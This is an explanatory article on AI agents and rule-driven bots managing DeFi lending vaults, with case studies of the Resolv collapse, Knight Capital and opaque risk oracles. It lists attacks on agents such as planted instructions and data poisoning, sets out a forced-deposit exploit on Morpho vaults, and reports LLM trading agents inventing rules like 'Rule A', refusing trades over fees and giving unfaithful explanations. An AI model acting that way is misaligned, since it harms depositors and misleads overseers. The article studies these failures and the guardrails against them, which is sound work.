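# How AI agents can amplify losses at machine speed, and the guardrails that limit them

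## What vault curators do, and what AI agents now do for them

Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and other financial services that run on public blockchains. It uses smart contracts, which are programs that hold money and pay it out by published rules. A vault is a smart contract that pools deposits and lends them out across several markets. A curator is the person or firm that decides which markets a vault may use and how much it may put in each, in return for a share of the interest. Curation is a young and fairly small business. DefiLlama's *Curation as an Infrastructure Layer*, a profile of the curation firm kpk, puts it at 43 curators and about $6 billion, down from a peak near $10 billion in November 2025.

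At first, people did most of this work and simple bots handled the routine transfers. By 2026 some curation firms had brought in AI agents, software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. In *Where DeFi Curator Risk Management Breaks*, an article for the security firm MixBytes, Viktor Yurov warns that agents in charge of a vault can magnify losses faster than people would, unless four kinds of restriction limit them. Judging that claim requires knowing how a vault makes and loses money.

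### How a lending vault works

Borrowers in DeFi are mostly anonymous, so lenders cannot pursue them for repayment and require collateral, normally worth more than the loan. On Morpho, a lending protocol that held about $3.8 billion according to DefiLlama, each market pairs one kind of collateral with one kind of loan. The market's creator permanently sets five things: the collateral, the asset on loan, the loan-to-value limit, the interest formula, and the oracle, which supplies the price used to value the collateral. The limit and the formula must come from an approved list. The oracle does not have to, so the curator must assess it.

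Older protocols pooled all deposits, so one bad collateral asset could hurt every lender. According to *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025), a single failed attack on Aave, a large protocol of that type, left more than $1.5 million of bad debt and led to a freeze on several thinly traded assets. Isolated markets contain such damage, but they leave no way to replace a faulty oracle, so lenders can only withdraw any money that is left.

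The loan-to-value ratio is the debt divided by the value of the collateral. Morpho's *Blue Liquidation* starts its worked example with a borrower who posts collateral worth $100,000 in a market with an 86 per cent limit and borrows $70,000, a ratio of 70 per cent. If the collateral falls below about $81,400, the ratio passes 86 per cent and anyone may liquidate the loan. The liquidator repays the debt and takes collateral of the same value plus a bonus, which is about 4.4 per cent at this limit. Nobody has a duty to liquidate, so the bonus is the only incentive to do it.

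Lenders lose money when the price falls too far before a liquidator arrives. Below about $73,100, the collateral no longer covers both the debt and the liquidator's bonus. If the price dropped straight to $50,000, a liquidator would pay about $47,900 for all the collateral, and the remaining $22,100 of the loan would be unsecured. A loan whose collateral is worth less than the borrower owes is bad debt, and the market's lenders bear the loss.

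All these calculations use the oracle's price. If the collateral loses half its value but the oracle still reports the old price, the $70,000 loan looks healthy and no liquidation can start. Meanwhile, a new borrower can buy the same collateral for $50,000, post it at the oracle's price of $100,000, borrow $86,000 and never repay. Yurov names misconfigured oracles as the most common root cause of curators' losses in 2025 and 2026, though without giving a count.

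Interest depends on utilisation, the share of a market's money that is on loan. The formula in Morpho's *Interest Rate Model* is designed to keep utilisation near 90 per cent by making loans cheap below that level and expensive above it. *Morpho Adaptive Curve IRM*, a guide from Gauntlet, one of the larger curation firms, gives an example in which borrowers pay 4 per cent at the target. They would pay 1 per cent if almost nobody was borrowing, 10 per cent at 95 per cent utilisation and 16 per cent if all the money was lent. If the market stays fully lent, all of these rates double in about five days. Lenders receive the borrowers' rate multiplied by utilisation, less any fee, so their return before fees rises from 3.6 to 16 per cent as utilisation goes from 90 to 100 per cent.

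That rise is meant to attract new lenders and push borrowers to repay. But when borrowers empty a market by borrowing against collateral that has collapsed in value, utilisation goes to 100 per cent, and the worst market available to the vault shows the highest yield.

A depositor who puts $10,500 into a vault at $1.05 a share receives 10,000 shares. In the second-version vaults that Morpho describes, the money goes to a default market if the vault has one, and otherwise sits idle. The vault may later move some of it to markets with better rates. Interest raises the share price, and at $1.08 the depositor could withdraw $10,800. The vault pays withdrawals from idle money first and then from the default market. If borrowers have taken all the money in that market, the depositor can wait, or can swap the shares for a direct claim on one of the underlying markets at a penalty of up to 2 per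 cent.

If bad debt destroys 2 per cent of the vault's assets, the share price drops from $1.08 to about $1.06 and the depositor's holding falls to $10,584, even if the depositor had never heard of the market where the loss occurred. The drop may come late because, under the accounting in Morpho's *Handling Bad Debt*, the vault keeps valuing a bad loan in full, with interest, until someone liquidates it. Depositors who withdraw before then take out too much, which leaves a larger loss for those who stay.

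### Who may move the money

Four roles control a version 2 Morpho vault. The table is based on Morpho's *Roles & Capabilities*. A timelock is a mandatory delay between announcing a change and making it, and a cap is the most the vault may lend against a given risk.

| Role | Usual holder | What it may do | Damage if a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A wallet that needs several people's signatures | Appoint and replace the curator and the sentinels | The thief can install a new curator |
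| Curator | A wallet that needs several people's signatures | Choose markets, set caps and fees, appoint allocators; lowering a cap takes effect at once, while nearly everything else waits for a timelock | The thief can announce riskier settings, and others have the length of the timelock to react |
| Allocator | Often a bot | Move money between approved markets, up to the caps, without delay | The thief can misplace money among approved markets but cannot add a market |
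| Sentinel | A bot, a community vote or a trusted outsider | Pull money out of markets, lower caps, cancel pending changes | Little, since the role cannot add risk |

The curator makes few decisions, and makes them slowly. Morpho's *Curator* describes these decisions as strategy. The allocator does the daily work within the limits they set. The allocator's role is the natural one to automate because its moves are frequent, limited in scope and need no waiting period.

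Morpho rates the harm from a rogue allocator as mild, meaning a lower yield or a temporary shortage of cash where it is needed. That holds only while every approved market is sound. A market can go bad long after the curator approved it, and an allocator can then move depositors' money into it, up to the cap, in one transaction without breaking any rule. The resulting loss is permanent.

### People, fixed rules and language models

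Curation can mean three different things. In manual curation, people make each allocation decision. In rule-driven automation, software follows fixed instructions, such as moving money to the market with the highest rate until it reaches a cap. An AI agent uses a language model to choose each next step from what its tools return, which may include prices, code, news or forum posts, without a complete list of instructions to follow.

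The industry's vocabulary blurs the last two. In its announcement on Morpho's forum, kpk advertises "agent-driven liquidity management" and a system of several agents, including one to rebalance the vault and one to leave deteriorating markets. Only DefiLlama's longer profile makes clear that these are deterministic programs and "not AI systems". Vaults were therefore already operating at machine speed before they used language models. In one case, a kpk vault rebalanced about 45 seconds after receiving a deposit of about $1 million. The rebalancing program has carried out more than 4,500 such transactions since October 2025.

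*A Systematization of Knowledge on DeFi Vaults* (Mancino and Pennella, 2026) sorts strategies by how they execute. Some hold a position unchanged, some follow fixed triggers, some adjust their own settings to market signals, and some let a bot's operator choose actions within limits. None of these needs a language model. An AI agent would fit best in the last group, which Mancino and Pennella think suits cases where the right action can't be specified in advance but limits on it can.

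The distinction matters because many of the recorded losses come from rule-driven automation. In March 2026 attackers exploited Resolv, a stablecoin issuer, and automated allocation kept sending vault money into markets that had accepted Resolv's tokens as collateral. Chaos Labs' *DeFi's Contagion Loop* attributes this to software that responded to utilisation without checking whether the original reasons for lending still held. Chaos Labs sells risk services in competition with Gauntlet, which it singles out for criticism, but the mechanism it describes is what one would expect from the interest formula.

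Such a case shows what a fast allocator does with a misleading signal. An AI agent with the same powers could make the same mistake just as quickly, but the case doesn't establish that it would. A language model that had read the first reports of the attack might have pulled the money out. It might also have convinced itself that the 16 per cent yield was worth pursuing, or believed a false all-clear posted by the attacker. A fixed rule could not be misled by such a post because it doesn't read messages.

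### The MixBytes argument

Yurov's article lists eleven ways curated vaults lose money, including faulty oracles, stolen keys, positions too large to exit, and automated allocators that put money into failing markets. The last item is AI agents, where Yurov focuses on attackers who poison an agent's data, plant instructions in the material its tools fetch, manipulate outside signals, steer the agent towards the wrong target, or take over its permission to trade. Yurov says less about agents that simply make mistakes, although the same reasoning applies to them.

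Yurov's three-sentence argument rests on four premises. First, an agent acts faster than a person. Second, its failures are opaque, so people struggle to tell that something has gone wrong, or what. Third, one agent works in several markets, so a single error can hit all of them. Fourth, a human curator would notice at least an obvious anomaly, whereas the agent acts on it. Yurov concludes that without strict guardrails, agent-run vaults "can amplify losses faster than manual operations".

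Speed alone does not prove Yurov's conclusion, because a fast agent can also leave a failing market quickly. He relies on this point elsewhere in the article, where he says that humans take minutes to hours to react, notes that attacks unfold within blocks (the batches in which a blockchain records transactions, seconds apart), and tells curators to install automatic circuit breakers. The comparison with manual operation depends on the fourth premise. If the human curator is asleep, or sees the odd price and believes it, a manually run vault suffers the same loss more slowly, and the agent's disadvantage shrinks to whatever someone could have rescued in the extra time.

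It is also a claim about what can happen. Yurov writes that every item on his list has occurred in live systems, through attacks or accidents, but he names no vault that lost money through an AI agent, and he closes by calling agent-run vaults an emerging model. MixBytes sells security reviews of systems like these, which is a reason to want separate evidence for each premise but not to dismiss them.

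The remedy is four guardrails, restrictions on an agent that the system enforces outside the model:

- A hard limit puts a ceiling on size, share or loss that holds whatever the agent decides.
- An allowlist names the actions, venues or recipients that the agent may use, and the system refuses everything else.
- A fallback rule is a fixed instruction that takes over from the agent when a stated condition is met.
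- A veto is a person's power to cancel an action that would otherwise go ahead.

Yurov words these guardrails more exactly in a checklist for curators later in the article. The limits should apply per market and per transaction, the fallback rules should cover missing or contradictory data, and the veto should be mandatory for changes of strategy. Read literally, the last item lets an ordinary transfer between two approved markets go through without human review, so the other three guardrails would have to catch a harmful one. Transfers of this kind did the damage in the Resolv markets.

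### How far agents had got in 2026

The best-documented agent in curation is Aria, which Gauntlet built in-house and began using in the first quarter of 2026. *Building Risk-Aware AI Agents for Vault Curation* (He and Chitra, 2026), written on Gauntlet's behalf, reports that by August Aria had triaged more than 450 live risk alerts about drifting prices, spikes in utilisation and loans close to liquidation. Aria separates conditions that will resolve on their own from those that need a person, and posts its analysis. It also drafts and reviews code and helps with research and the launch of new vaults. The paper doesn't report how often Aria's triage was wrong. That would be the most useful figure to have, because a person may never see an alert that Aria wrongly marks as harmless.

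Gauntlet manages risk on more than $1.5 billion of deposits, but Aria does not control that sum. Any change Aria initiates in a production system takes effect only after one or two people approve it. This is stricter than Yurov's veto, under which an action proceeds unless someone objects.

He and Chitra give several reasons for the arrangement. Gauntlet already requires more than one signature when people move capital, and sees no reason to require less of software. Markets can change within a single block, and models trained on calm conditions fail when it matters most. Analysts have to read legal documents to assess the credit risk of some collateral. There is also no room for experiments, because every error costs depositors money. Their next step is to let an agent act alone on a very narrow task, perhaps one type of rebalance on one vault, using only calls that the vault's human owner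 has permitted in advance. The contracts for this exist, but Gauntlet expects agents to use them in the "medium term", and considers checking an agent's reasoning before it acts one of the unsolved problems.

Sentora, another curator, wants to go further. Its article *Why Vault Curation Belongs to Machines* argues that human teams can no longer keep up, and proposes that people choose the objectives, risk tolerances and loss limits while software handles all execution. Sentora's longer report, *AI Agents, Verifiable Curation, and the Future of Modular DeFi*, splits the job among five agents, including one to assess assets, one to optimise allocations and one to guard against risk. Sentora would profit from the change, and the article identifies no vault that already runs this way.

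In April 2026, Morpho released a test version of tools that let AI agents use the protocol as customers, looking up vaults and preparing deposits or loans. The tools do not give an agent an allocator's power over other people's deposits. The agent produces an unsigned transaction, which does nothing until a key holder signs it. Morpho's *Get Started* warns that the tools are not ready for production systems.

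In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects finance in general to stay near this point for a while, with agents as supervised assistants, monitors and narrowly confined executors. Public data cannot show whether vaults have already moved past it, because a blockchain transaction records which key signed it but not whether a person, a rule or a language model made the decision. ASPERN, a little-known site that tracks automated funds, counts about $4.7 billion in 335 vaults where it has observed undeclared automated execution. Vaults that operators declare as software-run, or that sit on platforms built for the purpose, hold only about $1 million. Fixed-rule bots like kpk's may account for almost all of the larger figure.

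## How speed enlarges a loss before anyone can stop it

Few people would dispute Yurov's first premise, that an agent acts faster than a person, but the danger to a vault depends on how much the agent can do before someone stops it. The response time runs from the start of an error to the action that stops it, and includes noticing the error, deciding what to do and doing it. Machine speed here means the number of actions an agent completes in one response time. An agent that makes one move an hour is slow if its supervisors can stop it within ten minutes, but fast if nobody checks on it from Friday evening to Monday morning, because it can make about 60 moves by then.

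### A bound on the loss

Suppose an allocator starts sending money to a market that has failed. Four quantities limit the damage:

- *r* is the most money it can misallocate per minute.
- *T* is the response time in minutes.
- *s* is the share of the misallocated money that the vault never gets back.
- *M* is the money within the allocator's reach.

By the time people stop it, the allocator has sent at most *r* × *T* to the failed market, and the vault loses a share *s* of that. It cannot lose more than the allocator can reach. So:

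loss ≤ the smaller of *M* and *r* × *T* × *s*

The bound covers only money that moves after the error begins. Anything the vault had already lent in the failed market is a separate loss, which a slow curator would suffer too. *M* is often much less than the vault's total deposits, because a vault can withdraw from a market only money that isn't out on loan. At 90 per cent utilisation, only a tenth of a market's money is available, and all its lenders compete for it.

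In a hypothetical example, an AI agent allocates a $100 million vault among eight approved markets and can move $2 million a minute. For simplicity, no cap applies, and seven of the markets are large enough for the vault to withdraw freely. The eighth is almost empty. Its collateral suddenly becomes worthless, but its oracle still shows the old price. Borrowers post the worthless collateral and take what little money the market has, which drives its interest rate to the maximum. Because this market now offers the best yield, the agent sends it $2 million. Borrowers take that as well, the yield stays high, and the agent sends another $2 million.

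People stop the agent after 40 minutes. None of the money comes back, so *s* is 1 and the loss is 2 × 40 × 1, or $80 million. A curator who moves $2 million once a day and misreads the market just as badly would lose at most $2 million in the same 40 minutes. If nobody noticed the failure for a week, the curator would lose about $14 million, while the agent would lose the whole $100 million in the first 50 minutes.

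Rate and response time have equal weight in the formula. Halving either one cuts the agent's loss to $40 million.

### The Resolv collapse

The best-documented case in vault lending began at 02:21 UTC on 22 March 2026. Resolv issued USR, a token meant to be worth one dollar and backed by other crypto assets. About 102 million USR were in circulation. To get new USR, a customer deposited USDC, a more established dollar token, and an account run by Resolv then set how many USR the contract would create. As OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) explains, the contract never compared that number with the deposit. An attacker stole the account's key, deposited 100,000 USDC and created 50 million USR. A second transaction created another 30 million.

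The attacker sold these tokens for about $25 million in other assets. According to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026), USR fell to $0.025 in its main exchange pool within 17 minutes of the first transaction.

Morpho's lenders had little at stake at that point. The main market exposed to the collapse accepted wstUSR, an interest-bearing form of USR, as collateral, and Chaos Labs puts the money supplied to it before the attack at less than $5,000. But the oracle kept the old price. OAK Research describes a price fixed permanently at $1, while Russo and Capozzalo (2026), in *DeFi's Curator Model Faces Scrutiny*, describe a daily figure for wstUSR that froze near $1.13 when Resolv shut down its contracts. Either way, a trader could buy 1,000 USR for $25 at the lowest price and, in a market that valued USR at $1 and had a loan limit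 of 91.5 per cent, borrow up to $915 against them if lenders had supplied enough money.

Much of it came through the Public Allocator, a Morpho contract that moves a vault's money from its other markets to one where borrowers want more. Anyone can call it, including a borrower, within limits the curator has set beforehand (c4lvin, 2026, *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit*). Normally this helps borrowers find money and depositors earn more. That night it let traders with worthless collateral borrow from vaults that had hardly lent to the failed market.

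The automation followed rules, and no language model chose the transfers. Robdog of Cork Protocol, which sells protection against such failures, writes that automated vaults treated full utilisation as a high yield and sent in USDC. *ATM Council Updates*, a report posted on the Arbitrum blockchain's governance forum, records that lenders' rates briefly went above 30 per cent on Fluid, another lending protocol.

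The table combines times and losses from several accounts, mainly the unsigned analysis *Resolv USR Exploit* (2026), OAK Research, Rekt's anonymous investigation *Resolv Labs*, and a tally Chaos Labs made the next day. All times are in UTC.

| Time | Event | Reported loss or exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 02:21 | Attacker creates 50 million USR, and 30 million more within about nine minutes | |
| Minutes later | A price alert makes kpk's software block new lending to an affected market | No loss, on about $222,000 of exposure |
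| By 02:36 | Inverse Finance, another lending protocol, pauses its market | About $340,000 |
| 02:38 | USR trades at $0.025 | |
| 02:41 | Money from Gauntlet's vaults begins to reach the failed wstUSR market | |
| 02:46 | Monitoring software at the curator Re7 Labs flags the attack | |
| 03:00 | The curator 9Summits intervenes | See 12:33 |
| 03:00 to 03:02 | Re7 sets its caps to zero | About $428,000 |
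| About 04:10 | Gauntlet's automatic supply stops | About $6 million |
| About 05:20 | Resolv pauses its own contracts, after a slow collection of signatures | |
| 12:33 | Attackers force deposits on 9Summits' vault in 32 transactions | About $41,000 |

Re7 took its first countermeasure 39 minutes after the attacker's first transaction, and 25 of those minutes passed before its monitoring raised an alert. So the 40 minutes in the invented example are realistic for a professional firm in the middle of the night. Robdog reports that some curators began changing their transfer limits within 12 minutes, while other systems were still sending money in.

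About $6.2 million entered the failed Morpho markets after the attack, 96 per cent of it from Gauntlet's vaults. If Gauntlet's share arrived evenly over the 90 minutes, it came at about $66,000 a minute, a thirtieth of the invented agent's rate. On the same assumption, Gauntlet would have lost about $1.3 million if it had stopped at 03:00, when Re7 and 9Summits acted, so the extra 70 minutes cost it around $4.7 million.

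Gauntlet's share depends on whether older positions are counted. The 96 per cent covers only money that went in after the attack. Chaos Labs includes older positions and puts total exposure at about $10.4 million for the Morpho vaults it lists, with two thirds of that in Gauntlet's vaults. Resolv's own vault and those of Clearstar, another curator, had about $1 million each. OAK Research attributes Gauntlet's losses to a slower response. c4lvin thinks the cause is still open, because Gauntlet may also have set looser transfer limits or managed more money. These three explanations correspond to differences in *T*, *r* and *M* respectively in the bound, and each would call for a different remedy.

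Some of the money was recoverable. In the largest failed market, borrowers owed $6.2 million against collateral that the unsigned analysis valued at $1.3 million, so *s* was about 80 per cent at that day's price. Depositors later got some compensation. The Defiant's *Re7 Labs Opens $223K USDC Compensation Pool for USR Exploit Victims* describes that pool and a $4.37 million payout that Gauntlet opened the same month.

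### How the money got into the failed markets

Chaos Labs blames the Public Allocator, and so does Sentora's *The Resolv Hack*. Both firms compete with Gauntlet. OAK Research first gave the same explanation, but revised it on 24 March, the day after publication, to say that attackers forced deposits on the vaults from outside. 9Summits, which helped with the correction, also has an interest in this version, because it presents 9Summits as the victim of an attack that came hours after it had taken precautions.

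Morpho's documentation confirms that such an attack is possible. Morpho's *Security Considerations for Vault Curators* describes how it works against the first version of its vaults:

1. The attacker buys shares in a vault that has a market with an inflated oracle price.
2. The attacker deposits money in that market in the vault's name, which raises the price of the vault's shares. The vault's caps do not prevent this, even at zero.
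3. The attacker borrows the deposited money back against cheap collateral.
4. The attacker redeems the shares at the raised price and takes other depositors' good money. The vault keeps a claim on the failed market.

OAK Research thinks the attackers paid for the first steps with a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction.

Morpho and Gauntlet, the two firms best placed to settle the matter, have published little about it. Morpho's page gives general guidance but not the amount of money that moved this way in March. On the day of the attack, Morpho's chief executive, Paul Frambot, said in a post relayed by Coinlive that about 15 of roughly 500 sizeable vaults had significant exposure and that curators had responded swiftly. Gauntlet's statement of 31 March, quoted in EtherWorld's *Resolv Moves to Recovery Mode After Exploit Fallout*, covers the removal of failed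 markets and the search for recoveries, but not why the money went in or why it took so long to stop.

Rekt's account combines the two explanations, with automatic allocation first and forced deposits later. The timing fits that order. Gauntlet's money started to move at 02:41, about 20 minutes before Re7 and 9Summits are known to have closed their vaults to the failed markets. While the Public Allocator was still open, attackers could get money through it more easily than with a flash loan and a forced deposit. The attack on 9Summits, by contrast, came nine and a half hours after the firm had intervened.

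Rekt's sequence would also explain a contradiction. c4lvin says that 9Summits kept supplying the failed market for about ten hours, but 9Summits says it acted at 03:00. The forced deposits came ten hours after the attack began and were in the vault's name, so they could easily look like the vault's own lending.

None of these accounts gives the amounts that make up the $6.2 million by route. Someone could calculate them, because the blockchain records automatic reallocations and outsiders' deposits as different calls. OAK Research's corrected article still attributes all $6.2 million to the Public Allocator in one line.

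When the Public Allocator moved the money, the curator had given standing permission for the transfers, and the losses grew until the curator withdrew that permission. A curator who approved every transfer by hand would have avoided them. With forced deposits, the attacker decides how fast the money moves. A vault run entirely by hand would have been just as exposed if it had the same market on its list. Losses from forced deposits therefore don't support Yurov's comparison between agents and manual curation.

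Speed was also not the root cause of either kind of loss. c4lvin identifies three conditions: an oracle that did not reflect the crash, a mechanism that automatically supplied more money, and traders who chose to borrow it. If the oracle had been correct, nobody could have borrowed more than the collateral was worth, however fast the money arrived. Without the automatic supply, the faulty oracle would have let traders take only the money already there, which was a few thousand dollars in the main market.

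### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A stock market case has a clearer record because a regulator investigated it. On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. This account follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled the case. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

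Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into pieces and send them to stock exchanges. In late July it installed new code, but a technician missed one server, and no one else checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried the marker that had once switched this function on, so they switched it on again. The function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting the function, so the server now kept sending orders to the exchanges after a customer's order was complete.

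Knight received 212 customer orders and made about 4 million trades from them in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. Knight lost only about 7 per cent of their value, because shares in real companies don't become worthless overnight, but that still came to roughly $10 million a minute. A person entering one mistaken order every ten seconds would have made 270 trades in the same time.

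*M* protected Knight less than it protects a vault, which can lose no more than its depositors' money. As a broker, Knight could take on positions much larger than its own funds before payment fell due, and it had no firm-wide limit that would automatically block further orders.

Most of Knight's response time came after staff had noticed that something was wrong. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the disabled function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Following them up could have prevented the loss. At the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The account collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly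 tell where the positions came from. The monitoring screen did not show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The people at Knight could therefore see the damage almost at once, but the router still ran for 45 minutes. A quicker diagnosis, or a way to stop the router without one, would have helped more than faster detection.

The SEC draws a general conclusion close to Yurov's, that without suitable controls the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The software at Knight was ordinary code, and the mistake was simple. The bound doesn't depend on what makes the decisions, so it applies equally to a forgotten function, a fixed allocation rule and a language model.

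### Getting money out

The bound counts only the harm that speed does, but a fast allocator can also leave a failing market early.

According to Hypernative's *When the Resolv Exploit Hit, kpk's Depositors Lost Nothing* (2026), a price monitor detected the fall in RLP within minutes of the exploit's first transaction. RLP is the Resolv token designed to absorb losses before USR. The monitor triggered kpk's exit program, a fixed-rule bot, which blocked new lending to the affected market. When a borrower later repaid a loan, the vault withdrew its money in the same block, and kpk reported no losses.

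Hypernative sells the monitoring service, and the case is weaker than its title suggests. kpk's exposure was small. According to the unsigned analysis, the largest RLP market held $13.3 million of collateral against $2.4 million of loans, so a slower lender there might also have lost nothing. DL News' *Onchain asset manager kpk declares ‘zero loss to depositors‘* reports that kpk still decided to make its triggers faster after the attack.

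kpk's program and the Public Allocator both acted quickly on the same night, but with opposite results because they responded to different signals. kpk's program followed the market price, which showed the collapse, while the Public Allocator served demand for loans, which rose because of the collapse. This supports Chaos Labs' view that the fault lies less in speed than in what speed is applied to.

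Money is also harder to take out of a failed market than to put in. An allocator can send in as much as it can reach, and borrowers will take it within moments, leaving nothing to withdraw. If the agent in the invented vault detected its mistake after ten minutes, it could stop sending money but could not get back the $20 million it had already sent. kpk had to wait for a borrower to repay. Its program's speed put it at the front of the queue, but when there is too little money for everyone, the first lender's withdrawal leaves less for the others.

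An agent's speed reduces losses only if the agent is right often enough. Suppose the invented vault has $10 million in the eighth market when the collateral fails. A slow curator who does nothing in time loses the $10 million. An agent that recognises the failure at once, while the market still has cash, loses nothing. An agent that misreads the failure moves another $80 million into the market and loses $90 million in all. The agent therefore does better than the curator on average only if it misreads fewer than one such failure in nine. It could misread more of them if it were able to move less money into the market, but would have to misread fewer if the curator sometimes got out in time. No vault has published the error rate needed to tell whether its agent meets this threshold.

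The calculation combines entering and leaving a market, but a vault can automate them separately. Mistakenly withdrawing $10 million from a healthy market that pays 4 per cent interest costs about $1,100 for each day the money sits idle, while mistakenly putting it into a failed market can cost the full $10 million. Speed therefore helps most when an allocator withdraws on a signal that tracks the collateral's real value and the market still has cash to pay out. It does the most harm when the allocator adds money on a signal that improves as the market fails, because each transfer prompts another and none can be reversed.

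## Why an agent's errors are hard to see

In the invented vault, each extra minute that people took to work out what was wrong cost depositors another $2 million. This is why Yurov's second premise, that an agent "can fail opaquely", matters: opacity lengthens the response time. He doesn't explain the phrase, which could mean any of three things:

- Hidden reasoning: the software that chooses the action runs where outsiders cannot inspect it.
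- Valid-looking errors: the wrong action has the same form as a right one and passes the same checks.
- Unfaithful explanations: the agent gives a reason, but something else caused the choice.

Hidden reasoning is mainly a problem for depositors and other outsiders. An error that looks valid takes longer to notice, and an explanation that doesn't reflect the agent's actual reasoning misleads investigators.

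### A program that outsiders could watch but not check

In February 2026, specialists could not establish whether the Slope2 Risk Oracle, a program Chaos Labs ran for Aave, had malfunctioned, even though they had a complete public record of what it did. The program sets part of an interest rate and, despite its name, supplies no prices. Its published design is a formula with no language model in it.

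Aave raises its borrowing rate gently until utilisation reaches a threshold, and steeply after that. The steep part is called slope2, and borrowers pay all of it only at 100 per cent utilisation. For loans of ether, it had stood at a fixed 20 per cent. Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* argues that a fixed slope makes rates jump whenever utilisation does, which can force many borrowers to unwind at once. The new program would start at 8 per cent and raise slope2 gradually for as long as utilisation stayed too high:

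new slope2 = old slope2 × e^(*k* × *φ* × Δ*t*)

Here *φ* is how far utilisation is above the threshold, as a share of the distance from the threshold to 100 per cent. Δ*t* is the elapsed time and *k* is a growth constant. Above the threshold all three are positive, so the formula can only raise slope2.

*Retro*, by LlamaRisk, a risk firm that Aave partly funds, compares this design with the public record. On 6 February utilisation passed the threshold, which was then 92 per cent. Six hours later, with utilisation at 95.4 per cent, the program cut slope2 from 8 to 6.5 per cent and left it there for 14 hours. It later raised slope2 to 9.75 per cent, held it there for 97 hours and then lowered it below 8 per cent again. On 15 February, with slope2 at 6.73 per cent, large withdrawals pushed utilisation to 99.85 per cent, which left depositors almost nothing to withdraw. The program took 43 hours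 to respond. The maximum borrowing rate at the time of the withdrawals was 9.18 per cent a year, compared with 22.45 per cent under the old setting.

LlamaRisk reports 125 consecutive hours below the published floor of 8 per cent, but the dates it gives, from 05:00 on 12 February to 10:00 on 16 February, span 101 hours.

Chaos Labs replied in the same thread that 8 per cent was a starting value, not an enforced floor. It wrote that it had deliberately cut slope2 because returns on staked ether were falling and high rates could have pushed borrowers into a disorderly exit. It said the long pauses resulted from limits on the size and frequency of updates, and noted that the episode caused no bad debt. LlamaRisk quotes the original proposal as promising bounds enforced "mechanically, not heuristically", which is hard to reconcile with a floor that the operator may lower at will. But the bounds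 and the value of *k* were not public, so outsiders could not settle the matter. They also could not tell whether a person or the program had made each choice, because Chaos Labs attributed some to its own judgement and others to its algorithm.

Neither firm is neutral. LlamaRisk supported the program when Chaos Labs proposed its settings, but a later proposal on Goverland, a governance site, cites the episode as a reason to give LlamaRisk a broader mandate. Chaos Labs has since announced it is leaving Aave.

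LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* made a broader complaint in March, after another Chaos Labs program triggered wrongful liquidations: "We can observe what lands onchain, but we cannot audit what generates it." LlamaRisk had spotted those liquidations within minutes even though the code was hidden, but without the code it was harder to tell whether other markets were about to suffer the same fault.

Depositors in an agent-run vault would be in LlamaRisk's position. He and Chitra expect agents to make decisions off the blockchain, while contracts on it enforce limits on what they may do. Anyone could then audit an agent's permissions, but only the operator would hold the records of why the agent used them.

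### Trades that passed every check

An operator with full access can still miss an agent's error if the action looks normal. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 agents that traded real ether for 21 days in a market called DX Terminal Pro. The researchers work for DX Research Group, which built and ran the market. The agents traded 12 speculative tokens called memecoins and did no lending.

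Each agent managed one user's money. The user set five sliders, including trade size and appetite for risk, and could write a strategy but not pick trades. About every five minutes, the system sent a language model the market data, the portfolio and the user's instructions, and the model had to reply with exactly one action: buy, sell or do nothing. All the agents used the same model, Qwen3-235B. The system made 7.5 million model calls, which led to about 300,000 blockchain transactions and $20 million in trading volume.

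Separate software rejected trades that broke fixed limits. It checked, for example, whether the token was on the permitted list and whether the account held enough money. The agents also could not withdraw money. Of the trades that passed these checks and went to the blockchain, 99.9 per cent settled. But the software did not check the reason for a trade, so a sale based on an imaginary rule could settle like any other.

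Such sales were common in testing. Before launch, when no user's money was at stake, the team sampled 4,900 reasoning traces, the text a model writes on the way to its answer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled the reason for each trade, each decision not to trade and each choice of size. The team compared the labels with totals that needed no interpretation, such as how often agents traded and how much of their money they invested. It then changed the prompt and replayed the same market situations to see whether the failure had shrunk. It made 24 revisions in about three weeks. All the figures in this table come from those tests.

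| Failure | What the agents did | Effect of the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented rules | Justified sales with rules that did not exist, such as "Rule A" | Share of sell decisions that cited invented rules fell from 57 to 3 per cent | Remove law-like wording, call past decisions context and not precedent, forbid invented rules |
| Fee paralysis | Refused to trade because of the 2.3 per cent fee, before they had considered the market | Among decisions not to trade, the share driven mainly by the fee fell from 32.5 to under 10 per cent | Mention the fee next to typical daily price moves of 10 to 50 per cent |
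| Soft numbers as rules | Treated rough guidance as a target | The activity slider worked in the right order again | Replace percentages with comparisons |
| Misread payout | Placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours for a crashing token whose holders were due compensation | Share of money invested rose from 42.9 to 78 per cent | Explain the compensation before the crash |

The fee problem shows how ordinary such an error can look. When the sentence about the fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, 3 per cent of traces cited it. When the team moved it to the first paragraph, 74 per cent did, although the model, wording and market were the same. Because the fee was real and a careful trader would consider it, nobody who read a single trace could have guessed that the order of the paragraphs had given it so much weight.

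A similar problem arose because the prompt included a suggested rate of doing nothing for each activity level, and the agents treated it as a rule. Agents on the highest setting, 5, traded on 8.3 per cent of their turns, less often than those on setting 3, who traded on 10.7 per cent. Some agents also read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to hold exactly that much. A lending vault's caps are also upper limits, so an agent that mistook a $30 million cap for a target would put $30 million into the market without breaking any limit.

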